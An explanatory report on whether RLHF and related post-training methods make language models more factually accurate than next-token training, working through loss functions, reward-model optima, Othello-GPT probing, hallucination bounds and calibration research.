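# Does reinforcement learning from feedback make language models more accurate about the world than next-token training does?

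## What do next-token training and training from feedback each reward?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across a very large body of existing text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model further, partly on example answers and partly on judgements of the model's own answers. This second phase is called post-training. The best-known method of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for ChatGPT in 2022, and most developers of chat models have since used some version of it.

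The two phases lead to very different text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Llama 3.1, gives the same name, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Nearly anyone would prefer the Tülu answer, but both models were right about who was president. There is dispute over how much of the improvement people notice after post-training is an improvement in accuracy.

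### Accuracy, and four things that are not accuracy

In this report, "semantic accuracy" means that what an output says, read in its ordinary meaning, is true or correct. The term is not an established one. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is semantically accurate, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and a sum with the wrong total are not.

Fluency and calibration are both separate from accuracy. The sentence about Sydney is as well formed as the one about Canberra. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Someone who answers "50%" to every item in a true-or-false quiz, where half the items are true, is perfectly calibrated but gives you no information about which items are true. A model that claims certainty every time and is right 95 times in 100 is very accurate but badly calibrated.

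Another question is what, if anything, makes the word "Canberra" in a model's output refer to a particular city. Understanding is harder to define, but accuracy doesn't require it, since a printed almanac can be accurate without understanding anything. The words "read in its ordinary meaning" let a marker score an answer by what a competent reader would take it to mean, without first deciding whether the model refers to or understands anything.

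### Next-token training copies frequencies

In next-token training the network reads a passage and outputs a probability for each candidate next token. The training program then computes a penalty from just one of those numbers, the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. Summed over the text, this is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

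Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the corpus, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. The penalty is zero if the network gave the actual token probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training nudges the weights to reduce the total penalty.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time, and that each name is a single token. If a model gives Canberra probability $p$ and Sydney the rest, its average loss at this point is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61 in natural logarithms. A model that gave Canberra 95% would be more accurate about Australia, but its loss would be higher, at 0.93. A model that gave Canberra 100% would have an infinite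 loss, because it would give Sydney zero probability and Sydney does appear in the corpus.

The result holds for any set of continuations. The average loss equals the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two probability distributions, and it is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Next-token training loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the text, including those of its errors.

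The frequencies that next-token training rewards a model for matching depend on all the preceding text. Canberra might follow 99% of the time in the opening of an encyclopedia entry, while Sydney might be the better prediction in a list of popular misconceptions. Real models never match these frequencies exactly. Most long passages occur only once, so a network has to generalize from other passages. The output also depends on how tokens are chosen. If Canberra is the most probable token and Sydney has a probability of 30%, a program that draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will print Sydney three times in ten, but one that always takes the most probable token will print Canberra every time. The loss itself rewards matching frequencies, so it favors the truth only as far as people who write about Australia's capital tend to get it right.

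### The same loss on chosen answers

Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because it is extending a pattern of questions. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

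The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or behaviour cloning. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they want, and continue next-token training on those pairs. The loss function stays the same, and the changes to the procedure are mostly minor. The program computes the loss only on the answer tokens and takes steps ten to a hundred times smaller than in the first phase. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired contractors, called labelers, to write the answers, and the set had about 13,000 training prompts. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

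Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so the model still does best by matching the frequencies in its training data. If every demonstration gives Canberra as Australia's capital, the best policy is to answer Canberra every time. If three demonstrators in ten write Sydney, training moves the model back toward the 70–30 split. Any gain in accuracy from SFT therefore has to come from the choice of training text.

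### RLHF, step by step

RLHF grew out of tasks for which nobody could write down a scoring rule. Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot. You can look up the name of a president, but not which poem is better, so asking people is about the best one can do. RLHF then treats factual questions the same way.

Training from feedback starts from a model that has been through supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a person ranks them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this process captures the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than human values more broadly.

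People are too slow to mark every answer in a long training run, so the next step is to train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number $r(x,y)$. The numbers acquire their meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which makes the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

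$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. A gap of 1 between two answers' scores means that raters favour the higher-scoring answer in 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula does not include the rater's reason, so a choice made after checking an atlas is the same kind of data point as one made because the rater liked the tone.

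Finally, the language model, here called the policy and written $\pi$, is trained against the reward model. It generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of answers that scored worse. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model normally gives the whole answer a single score, even if the answer is three paragraphs with one false date, so the algorithm has to estimate from many such scores which tokens lowered the score.

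The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy that chases its score too far ends up with text that no rater would like. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

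The charge is the KL divergence again, and $\beta$ sets its price. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home.

### Where the optimum lies

This problem has an exact solution. One can rewrite the objective, up to a constant and a factor of $-\beta$, as the KL divergence between the policy and a certain target distribution. Since a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, the best policy is the target itself:

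$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the model says Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%. If the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, and $\beta = 0.5$, Canberra's share is multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ to give 5.17, and Sydney's stays at 0.3. Dividing by the total of 5.47 gives Canberra about 95%.

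The penalty keeps the probability below 100%. Staying at 70% earns an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Going to 100% earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.18, for a net of 0.82. The optimum lies between the two and nets 0.85.

Now suppose the raters believe Sydney is the capital, so the reward is 1 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra. The same arithmetic gives Sydney a probability of about 76%. A user who always gets the most probable answer would now get the wrong one, where the base model would have given the right one. The optimisation still worked as designed, because it moved the model towards the answer with the higher reward. The raters need not be unanimous, since a reward gap of 1 corresponds to their picking Sydney in 73% of comparisons.

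Only differences in reward matter in this formula, so if raters score a true answer and a false one equally, their relative odds stay the same as after next-token training. The formula also multiplies the old probability to get the new one. If the starting model had given Canberra a probability of 0.1%, the same reward at the same $\beta$ would have raised it only to 0.7%, and if the starting probability had been zero, no reward could have raised it.

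### Leaving out the reward model, or the rater

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, aims at the same optimum by a shorter road. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the awkward $Z$ term cancels, so one can put the language model's own probabilities straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

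$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the answer $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. This quantity measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability.

DPO uses no separate reward model, and the basic version trains on a fixed set of chosen and rejected answers without sampling new ones. The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected answer's by more. Training with DPO on a pair where Canberra is chosen and Sydney is rejected could therefore make Canberra less likely than before and shift probability to text that was never part of a comparison.

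Verifiable rewards replace human judgement with a program that checks the answer and returns a positive reward if it passes and 0 if it fails. For arithmetic, the check can be a string match. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the program extracts the final figure from its working and compares it with 77. For code, the check is a set of unit tests. Lambert, who worked on the Tülu 3 project that coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", recalls that the team first planned to call them ground-truth rewards. It changed the name because a checker can accept many different correct programs without containing a single true answer.

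A check of this kind measures something much closer to accuracy than a preference does, but only for the parts of the answer it inspects. The string match passes 77 however the model arrived at it. The optimisation also still favours whatever is rewarded, right or wrong, when a program replaces the rater. In the example, the optimum is 95% Canberra when the answer key contains "Canberra", and 76% Sydney when it contains "Sydney" by mistake.

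### Three differences that could matter

If a model is more accurate after RLHF than after SFT, any of at least three differences between the two might be responsible: who produced the text the model trained on, whether training penalised wrong outputs, and what the training signal measured.

| Method | Who produced the text | Are wrong outputs penalised? | What the signal measures |
|---|---|---|---|
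| Next-token training | Authors of the corpus | No | Frequency in text |
| SFT | Demonstrators or another model | No | Match with a chosen answer |
| RLHF | The model itself | Yes, if they score badly | Predicted human preference |
| DPO | Usually this or other models, beforehand | Yes, if raters rejected them | Preference |
| Verifiable rewards | The model itself | Yes, if they fail the check | Passing the check |
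| Rejection sampling | Usually the model itself | No, only discarded | Whatever the filter measures |

Text that the model has just generated is called on-policy in reinforcement learning. It contains the model's characteristic mistakes, which a demonstrator would never think to write down, so feedback can penalize them. But feedback can't reward an answer that the model never generates. If Canberra has a probability of 0.1%, a run that samples 30 answers to the question has about a 3% chance of including it.

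SFT and RLHF also penalize different errors, because they average over different text. SFT averages its loss over the demonstrations, so it penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in them, including mistakes. RLHF averages over the model's own answers, so it penalizes the model for giving probability to answers that have little under the reward-weighted target. A model trained with RLHF can therefore settle on one good answer and rarely produce the others.

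When the next token in the training text is Canberra, the cross-entropy loss pushes down the model's score for Sydney, but it does the same to every other token, and it can't penalize an answer more for being false than for being irrelevant. A reward can be any number, so it could be 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which would penalize errors more than abstaining. Raters and checkers may not use such a scale in practice.

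Rejection sampling, the last row of the table, is a mixed case because it changes some of these things without the others. The model generates a batch of answers to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more. A reward model or a correctness check scores them, and the developers keep the best and train the model on those with ordinary SFT. This is supervised training on the model's own outputs, with the same loss as in the first phase. Thirty draws from the 70–30 model would contain about 21 Canberra answers and 9 Sydney answers. If an answer key filters them, only the Canberra answers remain, and the optimum of the fine-tuning is 100% Canberra, with no explicit penalty on Sydney and no reinforcement learning algorithm. If a reward model trained on the mistaken raters filters them, only the Sydney answers remain.

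Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) on why reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. They varied whether the training text was on-policy and, separately, whether the objective pushed down incorrect outputs. The source of the text accounted for the whole difference, and pushing down incorrect outputs had no discernible effect. But they measured how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, and pushing down incorrect outputs might still make a model considerably more accurate about the world.

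## How much accuracy does next-token training supply by itself?

Next-token training rewards a model for matching text, and keeping track of what the text is about often makes it easier to predict. For example, a corpus might consist of logs from a room with ten lamps. Each log starts with all the lamps off, lists fifty presses of the lamps' switches, and ends by reporting whether one lamp is on. There are only 1,024 combinations of lit and unlit lamps, but there are $10^{50}$ possible lists of presses, and no network has enough weights to store a prediction for each list. A network could instead get every final report right by keeping ten on-or-off values and flipping the pressed lamp's value at each press.

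In ordinary language too, there are far more ways to describe states of affairs than there are states of affairs. A network too small to memorise the descriptions can lower its loss by representing the states. This compression argument shows that representing the states would help, but not that training finds such a representation. Training might instead produce a simpler rule. If most of the logs ended with a lamp whose switch had been pressed once, the rule "pressed means on" would predict nearly as well as counting the presses.

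In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models build representations of the world or only memorise "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of whatever produces the text. They chose the board game Othello because they could check the answer there.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on games written as lists of squares, to predict the next square. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board, such as which squares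 are next to each other.

The researchers trained one copy of the network on 20 million computer-generated Othello games of random legal moves, and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games. On games outside the training set, the first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, from the generated training set. A network trained on the remaining games made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

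The team then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations, here whether each square is empty, black or white. The best two-layer probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the computation until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish. If the network uses this internal board to predict moves, its predictions should fit the edited position, and they did. The average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, was 0.12, against 2.68 without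 the edit. The result held even for positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), which can't have appeared in its training games.

Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and which of them is black changes every turn. When they trained a weighted-sum probe to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty", it labelled 99.6% of squares correctly. They could also flip a disc in the network's internal board just by adding a fixed vector to the activations.

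They also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so it may use a shortcut there. But editing the internal board still changed its endgame moves in the right way, so the network seems to run a shortcut alongside the full calculation. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy at recovering the board without supervision.

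So next-token training can, without any feedback, make a network almost perfectly accurate about a small domain. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue from interpretability research in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that pre-training alone may even give internal states content about the world, though only "in limited domains". Othello is about as favourable a domain as one could choose, because the moves so far determine the whole position, so the text leaves nothing out. The generated games also contain no mistakes, one short set of rules covers every game, and a computer can produce as many games as training requires.

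The championship copy gives some idea of how much this matters. It trained on fewer than 1% as many games as the other copy, its illegal predictions were about 500 times as common, and the best two-layer probe of its board was wrong about 9.4% of squares. The amount of text is not the only difference, because experts also choose their moves strategically. Ordinary text is a worse source than game records because an article about a mayor may never mention her birthday, writers make mistakes, and no rule lets a reader work out one person's birthday from another's.

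### Errors that many writers share

If the Othello generator had made an illegal move 5% of the time, the network with the lowest loss would have done the same. People's mistakes reduce accuracy more than random errors do, because many people make the same ones. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, a superstition or a conspiracy theory. They reported that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most tests. The loss function would lead one to expect this result, because a larger network predicts what people write more closely, and what people write on these questions is often false.

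TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so a newer model may do well because it trained on the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) did not include it among the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They classify repeated misconceptions as "garbage in, garbage out" errors and note that post-training reduces them. It helps that a corpus containing a popular misconception usually contains its correction too.

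### Why true text would still leave false output

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom were at OpenAI, argue that a base model would produce falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in its training corpus were true. Their proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They divide all plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and set up a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$.

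Any language model can sit this quiz without further training. One takes the probability the model gives to a statement and counts the statement as "valid" if that is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The $\text{err}$ on the left is the probability that the model generates an error, and the $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ on the right is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often real text is.

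The proof is short. The model can fail the quiz in two ways.

- It accepts some falsehoods. If it accepts a fraction $f$ of all possible errors, then each of them has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together the model generates them with probability at least $f$.
- It rejects some truths. Say that these make up a fraction $m$ of real text. The model must then give statements below the threshold a total probability of about $m$ as well, to within $\delta$. The true statements down there can absorb no more than $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, because each has at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest falls on falsehoods.

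Adding the two gives an error rate of at least $f + m - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}| - \delta$. Each kind of item makes up half the quiz, so the share of wrong quiz answers is $(f+m)/2$. The error rate is therefore at least twice that share, minus $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ and $\delta$.

To check the bound, suppose a model has to state the birthdays of people its corpus never mentions. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates per person, the threshold is 1/364, so every date's probability falls just below it and the model rejects them all, including the right one. It therefore gets half the quiz wrong, the ratio is 1/364 and $\delta$ is zero. The bound then implies that at least 99.7% of its answers will be wrong, the same error rate as picking dates at random.

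$\delta$ should be small because training rarely leaves a simple way to lower the loss unused. Suppose real text clears the threshold 70% of the time and the model's output only 60%. Multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by the same factor, and rescaling the total to 1, would then lower the loss. But $\delta$ has to be in the formula, because some models make no errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that looks answers up in a fixed database and otherwise abstains. Both have a large $\delta$, since their output is very unlike the corpus. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

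#### Facts that appear once

The bound doesn't give the number of facts missing from a real corpus, so Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 100 times, 80 of them Einstein's and the other 20 belonging to 20 different people. One-off mentions make up 20% of the total, so by Turing's estimate there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned belongs to someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. A model that states birthdays as often as the corpus does will nearly always be wrong about such people. This leads to the paper's best-known claim, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

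In this argument, the facts that appear just once in the corpus serve only to estimate how much the corpus leaves out. The errors are about the missing facts, so a model may make them even if it has memorised every fact that appears once.

The full theorem is also weaker than the slogan. It holds with probability at least 99%, and its minimum error rate is the share of one-offs minus three corrections. The first is $\delta$ again. The second is 2 divided by the number of wrong answers a question has, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The third is $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. It is 1.5 points for 100 million examples, 12 points for a million, and 90 points for 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the minimum is therefore too low to be useful. So "at least 20%" is roughly right for a very large collection of facts.

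Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of one-offs, so matching the corpus doesn't force errors about facts that the corpus repeats. In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) remark that models rarely get country capitals wrong, and these all appear repeatedly. Next-token training on decent text can therefore be trusted for such often-repeated facts.

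#### What the argument assumes

The theorem about one-offs assumes that the corpus has no errors, that questions come up as often as they do in the corpus, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues point out that the model would probably make more errors without these assumptions. But they also assume that each answer is random and independent of the others, so that nothing the model learns about one person helps with the next. The share of one-offs is a fair guide to errors only where facts have no pattern; where there is a pattern to learn, the model can make fewer. The assumption is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of nationalities, which a model can often infer from a name. It is false of Othello, where the network made almost no illegal moves even though most test games had never appeared in training.

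Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large chat model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The question is hard partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. This doesn't directly illustrate the theorem, which is about base models, because the chat model had already been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses survive post-training for a different reason, which is that grading rewards guessing.

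No published paper seems to refute the bound, but *Innovation* (2026) bears on how it relates to truth. That paper examines the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, from which the later work grew. In that framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of documents might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version avoids this by letting $\mathcal{E}$ be any set of errors, including the set of false statements. But it then has to assume that the corpus contains none of them, so the bound's connection to truth depends on a condition that real corpora don't meet.

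### Output without evidence

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion without counting facts. A trained model's output depends on its corpus and the prompt, so if the world were different but both of those were the same, the model would produce the same sentence. Joe Biden won the 2020 American election, but some combinations of corpus and prompt make "Donald Trump won" the most probable output, and the training procedure never compares either sentence with the result. Statisticians would call the truth "unidentified", meaning that the data fit equally well whatever the truth is.

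A language model trained only on verified statements can still write false ones. Language models are useful because they write new sentences, and a new sentence can closely resemble true ones but mean something different.

Bouyamourn's proof that next-token training can't guarantee truth is hard to fault, but it is a much weaker guide to how accurate base models are. The proof changes the facts while keeping the corpus fixed, whereas real corpora tend to change with the facts. If Biden had lost the election, newspapers would have printed something else. Bouyamourn partly concedes this in a footnote, observing that encyclopedia writers have already turned facts into text. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so the same text can't fit two states of the world. How well text identifies the truth depends on how closely writing tracks its subject, and that varies by topic, for example between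 capital cities and birthdays. Bouyamourn also says explicitly that the theorem doesn't mean models always hallucinate.

Bouyamourn's proposed remedy is evidential closure, a condition that requires a model to output only statements for which it has evidence, or paraphrases of them. Bouyamourn sketches a way to enforce it through rejection sampling. Developers collect verified statements and their paraphrases, and a filter replaces the model's candidate answer with "I don't know" unless it matches something in the collection. This would be very safe, but the model could say only what somebody had verified. The filter would reject even a correct deduction from two verified sentences, because the deduction paraphrases neither. Bouyamourn offers the procedure as a conceptual point, with no experiments, and expects that reinforcement learning could do something similar more efficiently. If so,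 feedback would supply a check that the next-token loss lacks.

### What happens to calibration

If a base model gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, those probabilities contain some information about how unreliable the model is, even if the printed answer doesn't show it. The argument for a small $\delta$ suggests that next-token training pushes a model towards calibration. However, $\delta$ measures calibration at only one threshold, and even a model that gives every possible string the same probability passes that test.

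Early measurements used multiple-choice questions, with the probability a model gives to each letter serving as its confidence in that answer. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on questions in a suitable format. Models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature, a setting that evens out a model's probabilities, corrected most of the problem. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plotted the same comparison for a single model before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4's confidence in an option matched how often that option was right before reinforcement learning, but the match was clearly worse afterwards.

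The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows how calibration can worsen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on 70 of them. Suppose also that raters like firm answers but can't tell which are right, so training favours the model's top answer every time. With the earlier figures, a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the model's confidence rises from 70% to about 95%. Its top answers haven't changed, so it is still right on 70 questions. The formula also explains why changing the temperature could undo much of the harm, since training has kept the answers in the same order and distorted only the gaps between their probabilities.

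Confidence in a letter is a narrow measure, however. In free text a model can say "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", and the probability of each depends on phrasing as much as on knowledge of geography. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, deals with this by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those that mean the same. The share of samples in the largest group serves as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, even though next-token training doesn't explicitly target meaning.

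Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument much like the one for $\delta$. If a model gave too little weight to one meaning, shifting probability towards it would lower the loss. Training should make that shift wherever the network can do so easily, which it can if it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. Calibration should therefore fail where the answer emerges only in the course of a long calculation, and they found that it does when models reason step by step. It also fails after post-training with reinforcement learning. This last result extends the older multiple-choice finding to ordinary answers, and it means that some of what post-training removes is information about which answers to trust.

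Kalai and colleagues, however, write in their 2026 paper that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, meaning that their output should not match the corpus. A model that says "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, where the corpus would have given a date, breaks that match and is better for it. A model whose confidence has risen from 70% to 95% with no gain in accuracy is also poorly calibrated, but its users are worse off. To tell these cases apart, the 2025 paper suggests stating in each question how sure the model must be before it answers, varying that threshold, and checking whether the model abstains when its chance of being right is below it.

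## Why can correct demonstrations teach a model to make things up?

In April 2023, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argued that supervised fine-tuning can make a model less truthful, even when developers train it on true answers to correct errors it copied from its corpus. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made the argument in a lecture at UC Berkeley on 19 April, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Goldberg (2023) repeated it in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning if they want truthful answers.

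According to The Decoder's report on the lecture, Schulman compares a pretrained network to a store of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use the store. Suppose a demonstrator writes that the genre of Star Wars is "Sci-Fi". The network almost certainly has this fact already, so the example teaches it to give answers that it knows. ("Knowing" a fact here means only being able to produce it when asked.) Now suppose the demonstrator writes that the Han Solo spin-off is called "Solo", but the pretraining corpus didn't contain this fact. The answer is still true, but the network doesn't have it in the store, so the example teaches it to answer without knowing. The demonstrator can't tell the two examples apart, because they differ only in whether the network already has the fact.

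Goldberg argues that when a model is trained to give an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise that one question and its answer. This is harmless but useless, because developers want the model to handle questions outside the training set. Or the model may generalise, in which case it learns to make things up. The argument applies only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, not to stories, or to summaries and translations, where the prompt supplies the content.

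Copying a stronger model has the same problem. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has facts that the small model lacks. Goldberg added that the small model may also learn the opposite error, saying "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but ChatGPT couldn't. Leo Gao had already raised the basic worry in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*.

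### What feedback is supposed to add

Someone who scores the model's own answers doesn't need to know what the model knows. Answers based on the model's knowledge will mostly be right and score well, while guesses will mostly be wrong and score badly. Goldberg argues that, in the long run, low scores should push the model towards relying on what it knows or abstaining.

Goldberg gives another argument from learning theory. A learner who sees only correct examples can keep a wrong rule forever if the teacher leaves out the examples that would expose it. Suppose the rule is "powers of two", but the learner has settled on "even numbers". If the teacher shows 2, 4, 8 and 16, all four fit the wrong rule. A learner who can ask whether 6 is allowed will find the mistake at once, even if the teacher is obstructive, as long as the answer is truthful. Similarly, demonstrations that answer every question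 fit both "answer everything" and "answer only what you know".

This result describes the worst case. A learner who assumes the teacher picks examples at random would soon find it odd that 6, 10 and 12 never come up. Goldberg also puts less weight on this argument than on the one about missing knowledge, because demonstrators may not be so careless in practice.

Goldberg admits that feedback also has trouble teaching a model to abstain, because it can't reward an "I don't know" that the model never generates. He suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstaining and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Schulman proposed a similar combination, in which demonstrations teach the model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. Goldberg warns that under either kind of training a model may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

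### When it pays to answer

Goldberg suggests a very high reward for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error, and remarks that this is hard to get right. One can at least work out what a given set of rewards favours. Let a correct answer earn 1, abstaining 0 and an error $-c$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected reward for answering is

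$$p - c(1-p) = p(1+c) - c$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

- With $c = 0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know".
- With $c = 1$ the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.
- With $c = 3$ it should answer only above 75%.

Someone guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Guessing is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none. But if a wrong answer loses even 0.01 points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 1%, and the birthday guess falls short of that.

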